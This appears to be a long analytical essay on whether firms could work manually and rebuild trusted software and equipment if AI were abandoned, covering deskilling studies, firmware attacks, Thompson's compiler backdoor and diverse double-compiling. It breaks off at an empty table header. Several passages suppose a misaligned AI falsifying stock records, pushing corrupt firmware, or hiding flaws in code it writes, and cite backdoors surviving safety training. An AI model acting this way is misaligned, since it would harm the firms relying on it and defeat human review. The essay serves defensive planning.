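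AI use is deepening. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August survey of 2,473 businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI had risen from 56% in 2024 to 86%, and 42% of users now applied it to financial analysis and business planning, up from 18%. These firms are not typical of small businesses, and even among them only 18% of users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. About 84% of the owners using AI said it had not changed their workforce, so most of these businesses probably still employ people who remember how to work without it.

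## Whether people can still do the work

A firm whose staff remember how to work without AI has an advantage, but working manually also requires enough people, the skill to do the work, written procedures and the authority to act. Automation can erode all four.

### What manual capacity consists of

A rough estimate multiplies three ratios:

*m* ≈ (people available / people needed) × (shift length / normal shift) × (speed / normal speed).

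"Normal" here means skilled staff working without AI. The food distributor once had eight planners and now has two. If both return to their old jobs and work 50% longer shifts at 70% of their former speed, they can do 2/8 × 1.5 × 0.7, or about 26%, of the old ordering work. If the firm has doubled in size since then, they can do only about 13% of its current ordering work.

Skill affects both speed and mistakes, but the formula ignores mistakes. Written procedures help because people can look up steps they have forgotten. People count as available only if they have the authority to act, so a planner who can't log in to a supplier's ordering page or approve a payment adds nothing to the total. Some people lose their authority just by not practising. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that US rules don't allow pilots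 to fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity.

These losses happen at different speeds. A firm can cut posts in a week, while skills fade over months and experienced staff retire over decades, taking with them whatever they never wrote down. Manuals go out of date because people have no reason to correct them once they stop using them. The distributor's old dispatch manual might still list a depot that closed three years ago. Authority is often the easiest to restore, because a director can approve new logins and spending limits in an afternoon. A lapsed professional licence takes longer to restore.

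So far, most firms seem to have kept their staff. Very few of the US firms using AI had cut jobs because of it, which should make it easier to return to manual work, although most used AI too lightly to have much reason to cut jobs. Some plants, by contrast, were built with no manual mode and never had manual operators.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Keeping the staff doesn't guarantee that they can take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses factories and aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator ends up watching a system that nearly always works and has to take over when it doesn't.

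Monitoring an automated process does little to maintain the skill needed to run it by hand. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. When the output starts to swing, the operator may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. The operator also takes over when something has probably already gone wrong, so the work demands more skill than usual.

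Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argued that people recall best what they use often, and that they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. One of the distributor's old planners might remember how to order yoghurt but not know which shops ran short last week or which supplier has been delivering late.

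She didn't think written procedures could close the gap, because they can't cover every possible fault. The operator has to notice when they don't apply and work out what to do instead. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have.

Her argument fits a sudden manual takeover better than a permanent one. If society abandoned AI, people would do the routine work every day as well as handle emergencies, and would regain some of their skill through practice. The danger she described would therefore be greatest in the first days and weeks, when the stocks are also running down.

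Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Some workers evidently keep their skills up whether or not they are asked to. But her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it doesn't measure how much skill an operator loses.

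### Pilots who fly with automation

Airline pilots are a good test because they have worked alongside automation for decades. Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which a pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use.

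The pilots could still steer well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever switched off both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) to keep up their skills. Yet with both off, the pilots strayed from their course on just one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They missed more assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the differences in that phase were not statistically significant.

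Navigation was much worse. When the pilots had to use older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one completed all three phases without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and fly to a radio station, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

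The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified a failed instrument. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

Nobody had tested the 16 volunteers before they began using automation, so some might always have struggled with a failure that corrupts every airspeed reading at once. The sample is also small. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had a baseline in their 1971 experiment because they trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. Casner and colleagues report that the pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted surprisingly well, while cognitive skills such as recalling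 procedures and recognizing abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

This difference matters for AI because much of the work people now hand over to it is cognitive. The distributor's forklift drivers would probably manage after a few years away from the controls. The planners are the bigger worry, because their job is to keep track of what has happened and decide what to do next.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep more of their skill. The pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The suggestion is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people can't show that wandering thoughts caused the errors. More training doesn't necessarily help either. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the failures, perhaps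 because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

Evidence about AI in particular is thinner. The best-known study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

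Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, also without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and became less motivated and focused when it was off.

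The increase in examinations during the study is a serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The records don't include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they rushed.

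One of the study's secondary results also makes the fall harder to interpret. In the later period, examinations *with* AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps their skill had declined and the AI only partly made up for it. But a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. Replying to published letters about the study, the researchers described it as designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

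A newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the change from before AI to after it was not statistically significant in either group.

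The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are consistent with odds of finding a polyp up to 24% lower than before, and it didn't count polyps under 5 mm, which may be the easiest to overlook. Still, the trial followed the same doctors through all three phases and tested how they performed after the AI was gone, as it would be after a switch-off.

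van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, objected to the word "deskilling". If AI watches for polyps, they argued, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and judging what they find. This may well be a good trade while the AI is running. It is less reassuring if the AI has to go, because the skill that the doctors stopped practising is the one they then need.

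Even if we take the Polish result at face value, doctors kept about 79% of their former detection rate. A hospital that kept all its doctors but lost a fifth of their skill would be far better off than the distributor, which has lost three-quarters of its planners. Nearly all the measured evidence comes from occupations like medicine, where people still have their jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The losses may be larger where people have stopped doing the work altogether, but we can't tell from these studies how much larger.

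### Skills that people never learn

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good at the job. It adds that companies are already hiring fewer novices. Never-skilling takes longer than deskilling to damage a manual fallback, but it is harder to reverse because the novices have no earlier skill to recover. A firm can depend on its veterans for years, but after they retire it may have nobody who has ever done the job by hand.

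Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that on a later quiz taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Using AI saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant.

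How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Developers who delegated all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These subgroups had only four and seven members. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so stronger developers may have asked better questions.

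The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone knew a month later. Tom Smykowski, a writer quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that the experiment measured how people learn something new to them, not how AI affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, but the result is still relevant to newcomers to a trade, who have to learn things that are new to them.

By contrast, one experiment found that access to AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, from a baseline of 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent less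 time writing and more time reading and searching for information.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Knowing facts about gene editing is different from being able to fix a broken program, and the students took tests of only five multiple-choice questions. Contractor and Reyes found a similar split by type of use. Students who mostly asked the AI to explain things still had their test gains a week later, but those who had it do the work lost the improvement in their essays once they could no longer use it.

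Other evidence fits this pattern, though less conclusively. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. This may be because people who found the puzzles hard were more likely to ask. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* discusses a 2026 study by Bassner and colleagues whose title summarizes the result as "Less stress, better scores, same learning". It recommends AI tutors that give hints and leave students to do the thinking.

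*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had been on the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests selects people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. If so, an occupation that tests its entrants without AI could at least find out which of them can work without it.

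This evidence falls well short of showing that a generation is failing to learn its trades. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data from AI products mostly show people using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale. It explicitly doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. The usual figures on AI adoption would therefore look much the same whether a country was failing to train its future dispatchers and programmers or training them better than ever.

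### Rebuilding a workforce

Relearning is often faster than learning for the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorizing lists of nonsense syllables and timing himself as he relearned them. Dispatching trucks is a very different task, but the Norwegian colonoscopy results are at least consistent with a quick recovery. Some complex skills also last. In a 2011 study in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, cited by Casner and colleagues, Boet and colleagues reported that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator.

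Suppose a function once needed 1,000 people and only 120 practised staff remain, but 50 retirees agree to come back, as some did at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro after a cyberattack. If they all work shifts 50% longer than usual, at 70% of the former speed, they can do the work of 170 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 178.5 people. Manual capacity is then about 18% of what the function once needed.

Suppose half of them train newcomers, and each trainer can teach five people a quarter. The 85 trainers train 425 new workers, which brings the headcount to 595 after three months. If half the workforce keeps teaching at that rate, the headcount multiplies by 3.5 each quarter and passes 1,000 well before six months.

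People who are teaching full-time aren't doing the work, so only 85 people are left to do it in the first quarter, and manual capacity drops to about 9%. The table assumes that everyone returns to normal shifts after three months, that newcomers work at half the former speed in their first quarter and at 70% after that, and that the function trains only as many people as it needs to reach 1,000.

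| Period | People | Of whom teaching | Manual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, before teaching starts | 170 | 0 | 18% |
| First quarter | 170 | 85 | 9% |
| Second quarter | 595 | 81 | 27% |
| After six months | 1,000 | 0 | 62% |

Rebuilding a workforce almost from scratch in six months may still be too slow, depending on the bridging time. If people need 70% of normal output to avoid serious harm, stocks would have to cover the shortfall for the whole six months, which would take about 94 days' worth of normal output. An office that audits company accounts might be able to let that much work wait, but the food distributor has only three days of stock.

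If half the workforce teaches throughout, a function that starts with 17 experienced people instead of 170 takes only about five and a half months longer to reach 1,000, because each group of newcomers can teach the next. It would have almost no output in the meantime, though. With no experienced people at all, nobody could teach the first group, and someone would have to work the job out again from old manuals and by trial and error.

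Five newcomers per trainer per quarter is probably reasonable for routine ordering or dispatch, but far too optimistic for some professions. Research cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that trainee doctors must perform several hundred colonoscopies before they detect adenomas adequately. AI might help with the teaching, as it did for Contractor and Reyes's students, if society had time to plan the withdrawal and still trusted some of the models. If an emergency forced people to abandon AI all at once, the newcomers would have to learn from the 170.

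## Whether equipment and software can be rebuilt without the AI

Even practised staff can do little without working equipment and software they can trust. An AI system that has misbehaved may leave some of these damaged or suspect, and its owner then has to rebuild them. Much of the advice that security agencies publish on rebuilding after a cyberattack would also apply to removing a misaligned AI system.

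### The steps of a rebuild

A rebuild starts with a list of everything the AI system ran, wrote to or could have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *CI Fortify* (2025) tells operators of critical infrastructure to keep a current inventory of their equipment, with each item's role, location and dependencies. The food distributor would need to list its crane controllers, freezer monitors, servers and laptops. Without an inventory, staff have to walk round the building tracing cables, and any machine they miss could later put the altered software back on the ones they have cleaned.

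The firm then isolates the affected systems so that nothing can interfere with them during the work. Staff need to know where the connections are and which shared services the equipment needs. If the crane controllers check passwords on an office server, disconnecting the office locks everyone out of the cranes. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises member water utilities to remove such dependencies in advance, test their isolation plan and keep a hard copy of it.

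Isolation also creates manual work. The Australian guide asks operators to be able to run critical services in isolation for three months, and warns that any automated process that crosses the boundary will probably have to be done by hand. For example, orders from shops would no longer reach the distributor's warehouse system automatically, so somebody would have to type them in.

Next, staff erase each affected machine or replace it with a spare. If they can't clean a machine and have no spare, they must wait for a delivery or keep using equipment they don't trust.

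They then install software from trusted media, meaning copies the AI system could not have altered. The guide recommends offline, tested backups of firmware (the software built into a device), settings and procedures. A firm without these would normally ask its vendors for fresh copies, but that may not work in a widespread emergency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't trust their vendors, the internet or the telephone network.

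Restoring data is harder than restoring programs because data goes out of date faster. A year-old copy of the crane software may still work, but a year-old stock list is useless. Recent copies may be unusable too, since the distributor's backups already contain the false stock entries. A firm needs to keep backups for longer than tampering is likely to go unnoticed.

Staff verify the result by comparing it with something the AI system couldn't change, such as paper delivery notes or a hand count of a few aisles. Without an independent record, they can confirm that the system runs but not that it is correct. Finally, they reconnect the systems a few at a time and watch for problems. The firm's partners must also be ready, and some infrastructures need one another to restart.

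In an invented example of how much preparation could matter, an unprepared firm has to order new crane controllers, which take 12 weeks to arrive.

| Step | Days if prepared | Days if unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| List what is affected | 1 | 4 |
| Isolate it | 1 | 2 |
| Wipe or replace machines | 2 | 84 |
| Install trusted software | 1 | 5 |
| Restore data | 2 | 6 |
| Verify | 1 | 3 |
| Reconnect | 1 | 2 |
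| **Total** | **9** | **106** |

Even nine days may be too long. If the cranes stop and no food leaves the warehouse, manual capacity is zero, and three days of stock lasts 3 / 0.7, or a little over four days. The prepared firm could still get through if it rebuilt only the cranes at first and dispatchers planned routes by hand. The Australian guide recommends working out this kind of minimum in advance, so operators know which backups and spare parts they need most urgently.

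### Why efficient firms hold few spares

Suppose the distributor has 100 identical controllers, the small computers that run its cranes and conveyors. Each has a 2% chance of failing in any year, and a replacement takes about three months to arrive. On average, 0.5 controllers will fail during each three-month wait. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than three fail in that time is under 0.2%. Three spares are therefore enough, and a fourth would probably go unused until it was obsolete.

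This reasoning is sound for ordinary breakdowns, but it fails if one bad update disables all 100 controllers at once. Three spares would then replace only 3% of them. To cover that case, the firm would have had to buy 97 more controllers that it would almost certainly never use, and a competitor that didn't buy them would have lower costs.

Replacements also take longer to arrive in a correlated failure. If forty distributors each need 97 controllers and the factory can make 200 a month beyond its normal orders, the last distributor waits more than 19 months. Each distributor planned on a three-month delivery time, which was correct only while the others weren't ordering.

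Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, are one example of equipment that is hard to replace. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) reported a wait of two to four years, compared with months as recently as 2020. EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* gives average waits for the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of power leaving a power station. By the first quarter of 2026, the wait for step-up transformers had passed 160 weeks, or about three years, according to ColoradoBiz.

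The US Government Accountability Office found that some utilities keep no spare transformers because of the cost of buying and transporting them. Spares are also hard to share. Pereira (2026) reports in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design and that the biggest weigh around 400 tons, so a neighbouring utility's spare may not fit, and moving it is a major operation even if it does.

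Transformers are an extreme case, and stopping an AI system would not normally harm one. They matter if the system damages equipment before people stop it, as software can. The Australian guide cites Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Smaller equipment is often quicker to replace. The average wait for distribution transformers, which serve local networks, fell from a peak of more than 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks by mid-2025.

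Abandoning AI could also relieve part of the shortage. Data centres are competing with utilities for electrical equipment, so closing some of them would reduce demand and might release transformers and ordinary servers for other uses. Somebody would still have to check that the designs suit their new uses, move the equipment and wipe the servers.

### How damaged firmware creates a hardware shortage

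A device runs its firmware as soon as it is switched on, and the firmware usually also handles updates. If a bad update stops the firmware from starting, nobody can send a correction in the usual way. A technician may be able to reload the firmware on site with special equipment. Otherwise the device has to go back to the manufacturer or be thrown away, even if nothing is physically broken.

Attackers used firmware in this way on 29 December 2025, when they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, they logged in to controllers at the farms' substations through a default account and uploaded a corrupted file. They had inserted 240 meaningless bytes where the program starts, so each controller repeatedly hit an invalid instruction, crashed and restarted.

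At farms with another make of controller, the attackers ran a command to delete every file on the device. They also reset communication equipment and changed its passwords and network addresses to slow repairs. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

A misaligned AI system with permission to update devices could do similar damage, deliberately or by mistake. It could send the same bad file to thousands of controllers in minutes, but a factory has to build replacements one at a time. One lesson of the attack, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, is that devices that don't verify their firmware "can be permanently damaged".

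Investigators may also be unable to recover evidence from damaged devices. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that investigators traced an attacker's activity to a controller with a built-in cellular modem, but couldn't recover any data from it even in a laboratory. Such missing evidence makes it harder to list what is affected, which is the first step of a rebuild.

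One defence is for a device to accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Some of the Polish controllers supported this check, but none had it switched on, and a known flaw would have let attackers bypass it. A working signature check is good protection against an AI system that only operates the devices, but much weaker if the manufacturer uses the same AI to write its firmware, because a harmful update could then arrive with a valid signature.

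The Polish attack did less harm than it might have. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the national grid. Operator computers that didn't use the default password survived because the attackers failed to log in. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to wipe data at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Simple precautions can evidently keep a software attack from causing a long wait for replacement hardware, at least when the attackers rely on default passwords.

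### How a flaw can survive in clean source code

Programmers write software as *source code*, which people can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, the form a computer runs. If an AI system has tampered with an executable, the obvious remedy is to find clean source code and compile it again.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why this may not work. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a flaw in a compiler:

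1. Add code to the compiler that recognizes the Unix login program. Whenever someone compiles that program, the compiler now produces a version that also accepts a secret password.
2. Add more code that recognizes the compiler's own source code. Whenever someone compiles a new compiler, the old one now inserts both additions into it.
3. Compile this altered source code once, and install the result as the official compiler.
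4. Delete both additions from the source code.

The installed compiler is still compromised, even though the source code is now clean. A programmer could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Using the installed compiler to recompile the clean compiler source would produce another compromised compiler, which would put the secret password into the next login program it compiled.

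David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, reports that Thompson actually used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, that the group never detected it, and that the compromised compiler never left the organization. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the danger in a 1974 security review for the US Air Force.

Besides clean source code, the distributor therefore needs a compiler and an operating system that the AI system couldn't have altered, since Thompson pointed out that low-level programs other than compilers could hide the same trick.

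The attack can fail by itself if programmers change the compiler so much that the hidden code no longer recognizes it, because the flaw then disappears the next time they compile it. But as Wheeler notes, an attacker can give the hidden code several ways to recognize each program. An AI system that helps maintain the compiler would also have access to the changes in advance.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

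*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect this attack with an unrelated compiler. The simplest version applies to a compiler that was compiled with itself. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's executable, *s* its published source code, and *c*(*s*, *A*) the result of compiling *s* with *A*.

A sensible first step is to check that *c*(*s*, *A*) is identical to *A*. If it isn't, some part of the process is uncontrolled, and the full test can't succeed. But a compiler with Thompson's flaw would pass this check, because it reproduces the flaw along with everything else.

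The test itself uses a trusted compiler, *T*, and has two stages:

*X* = *c*(*s*, *T*)

*Y* = *c*(*s*, *X*).

*X* won't normally be bit-for-bit identical to *A*, because *T* translates the source code in its own way. But if *s* really is the source code of *A*, then *X* and *A* should behave identically when they compile something, so *Y* should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains a hidden flaw that isn't in *s*, *Y* will differ from *A*, because *A* wasn't used to make *Y* and so couldn't copy the flaw into it.

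Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that he knew to be maliciously corrupted. The proof requires that *T* and the computer it runs on contain nothing that would interfere with this particular test. *T* must interpret the programming language as *s* requires, and the compiler that *s* describes must always produce the same output from the same input. Whoever runs the test also needs a trustworthy way to obtain and compare the files.

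*T* can be slow or poor in other ways, and it can even contain malicious code as long as that code doesn't affect the result. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt *T* as well as *A*, in a way that worked on both.

Wheeler's shorter paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), suggests using a compiler much older than the suspect one, since its makers could hardly have planted a trap for a program that didn't exist yet. This is particularly useful against AI, because a compiler on a disc pressed in 2010 can't contain anything that a model from 2026 put there. The old compiler has to come from the original disc or a protected copy, because someone could have tampered with a version now on the internet.

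Few organizations would need to run the test themselves. Wheeler proposes that trusted bodies check important compilers and publish a *hash* of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The distributor could then compare the hash of its own copy with the published one.

The method proves only that an executable matches its source code. If the flaw is in the source code itself, *Y* will match *A* and both will contain it. So someone still has to read the source code, which Wheeler rightly considers far easier than reading an executable.

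### Whether old software can be rebuilt

Ordinary programs can also be checked by matching source code to executables. A *reproducible build* lets independent people compile the same source code and get an identical executable, so that they can check each other's work. The practice is spreading. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, had begun in May 2026 to block new packages that cannot be reproduced from moving towards its next release. Gevers said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions.

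Reproducible builds are useful only if somebody makes the comparison. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that very few independent verifiers exist, and that ordinary users benefit only if their app store or update tool warns them about a mismatch or blocks the program.

A program that can be reproduced today also may not be reproducible in a few years. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps from their source code. The versions dated from 2018 to 2026, and F-Droid had previously reproduced all of them exactly. The researchers managed to rebuild 15,831, or about 84%. Of these, 94% were identical to the originals, so roughly 79% of the whole sample could still be reproduced exactly.

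Older versions failed more often. About three-quarters of the failures happened because a *dependency*, another piece of software that the app needed, was no longer available. In a further 10%, the app's own source code had disappeared.

An 84% success rate could still be a problem for a firm that needs many programs. If it needs ten, and each has an independent 84% chance of being rebuilt, the chance of rebuilding all ten is only about 17%. The chances probably aren't independent, because programs often share dependencies, and a firm could usually manage without one or two of them. But F-Droid's apps may be easier to rebuild than most business software, since Nanni and colleagues chose versions that had already passed the test once.

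To get this far, the researchers recreated four generations of the operating system that F-Droid had used and worked around expired security certificates. Some old build software rejected its instruction file because it now contained newer kinds of entry, so they altered the software to ignore those entries. Someone trying to revive an old program in an emergency could face the same problems with less time and expertise.

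Missing dependencies are preventable, however. Nanni and colleagues cite an earlier study of Nix, a system that records exactly what each program needs, in which more than 99% of packages from 2017 to 2023 could still be rebuilt. A firm can also avoid compiling anything by keeping the finished executable offline, if it has a machine to run it on. With offline copies, a firm doesn't have to count on a server happening to survive a cyberattack, as one did at the shipping company Maersk in 2017.

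### What changes when AI writes the code

All these methods work best when people can identify a version of the software they trust, which becomes harder as AI writes more of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic is probably far ahead of most firms, and it sells the model in question. The figure covers new code, so much of the older code may still have been written by people. But the balance can shift quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, three months adds as much code as two years did at the 2024 pace.

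Suppose a company with a similar history decided in late 2026 to go back to its last software version from before AI wrote most of the code. That version would be nearly two years old, and by 2030 it would be about five. Going back would remove the suspect code along with every useful feature and security fix added since.

The old version might not run either. The food distributor's old routing program would have no record of depots that opened after the firm retired it. It might require stock data in a format the warehouse no longer uses, or fail to connect to the new crane controllers. F-Droid's old build software failed on newer data in much the same way, and the researchers got it working with fairly small changes. The distributor may also need only small changes, but it would need a programmer who understands the old program and can make them without AI.

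Old software is also easier to attack, because criminals have had years to learn its weaknesses. Isolating it from networks reduces this danger, but then it can't exchange orders with customers. A firm could avoid some of these problems by running its old software for a day each year and fixing whatever had stopped working. This would keep the old version usable, but a person would have to write or check each fix if the firm wanted to keep the software free of AI's work.

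AI-written code also changes what people should look for. Thompson had to remove his additions from the source code because someone might have read them. An AI system that writes most of the source code might be able to leave a flaw visible there, since people may not read every line carefully. Wheeler's test and reproducible builds would both pass such a program.

Retraining the AI system wouldn't necessarily make the code it writes afterwards trustworthy. Evan Hubinger and co-authors reported in 2024 that hidden behaviour they had planted in language models could survive safety training.

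### Whether people should presume tampering

Ordinary software practices offer a good reply to much of this. People review AI-written code before they use it, and they can test the result. They also keep a history of every change, so they can undo one that turns out to be harmful. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review the work instead of typing the code. On this view, anyone who wants to throw away working software should first show that something is wrong with it.

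The history of changes is probably the strongest part of this reply. If it records which changes came from the AI system, the firm can concentrate on those and keep the rest. The firm could also find the last version from before the system began to misbehave, which might be only a few months old. It would need accurate records, stored where the AI system couldn't rewrite them, and a reasonable idea of when the trouble started.

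Code review is less reassuring when there is much more code to read. Suppose an engineer spent a quarter of the week reading code in 2024 and now spends the whole week on it. If there is eight times as much code, each line gets half as much attention. Careful reviewers can focus on the most important parts, and other AI systems could help if people still trusted them. But someone reading quickly may miss a subtle flaw, especially one that looks like an ordinary mistake.

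Tests are good at finding programs that don't do what they should, but worse at finding ones that also do something extra. Thompson's altered login program would have accepted every correct password and rejected every wrong one except his secret password, so a tester would have had to try that password to notice the problem.

The amount of proof people demand should depend on why they are stopping the AI system. If the distributor stops it because it is too expensive, the firm has no particular reason to suspect the code the system wrote, and wiping everything would waste money. If the distributor stops it because the system falsified the stock records, the firm already has evidence of tampering and should check at least the other programs and data that the system could change.

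The demand for proof is hardest to meet if society abandons AI because nobody can tell sound models from unsound ones. People would then have a general reason to suspect AI-written programs but no specific evidence against most of them. Rejecting all AI-written code could do more damage than the flaws themselves, particularly if the replacement software was years old and barely ran. It would make more sense to start with the programs that could do the most harm, such as those that control cranes or approve payments, and leave lower-risk ones, such as the marketing website, until later.

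How long rebuilding software takes depends on what people kept. A food company with offline copies, a clear history of changes and a few programmers who know the code might check its most important programs in weeks. Without these, its staff would have to read unfamiliar code written by a system they no longer trusted, while customers waited for food.

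## What past outages show about working by hand

No society has abandoned AI after coming to depend on it, so the closest evidence comes from organizations that suddenly lost ordinary software. Some kept up most of their output by hand, but one large carmaker built nothing for about five weeks.

### Five outages

Four of the five outages below began with a cyberattack. Intruders cut off power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015. The malware NotPetya disabled computers at the Danish shipping group Maersk in June 2017. LockerGoga, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand a ransom, did the same at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019. An attack led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its systems around the start of September 2025. The exception was an accident in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers'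 Windows computers.

| Case | What stopped | What survived | Who did the work, and how | Output kept | Restoration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
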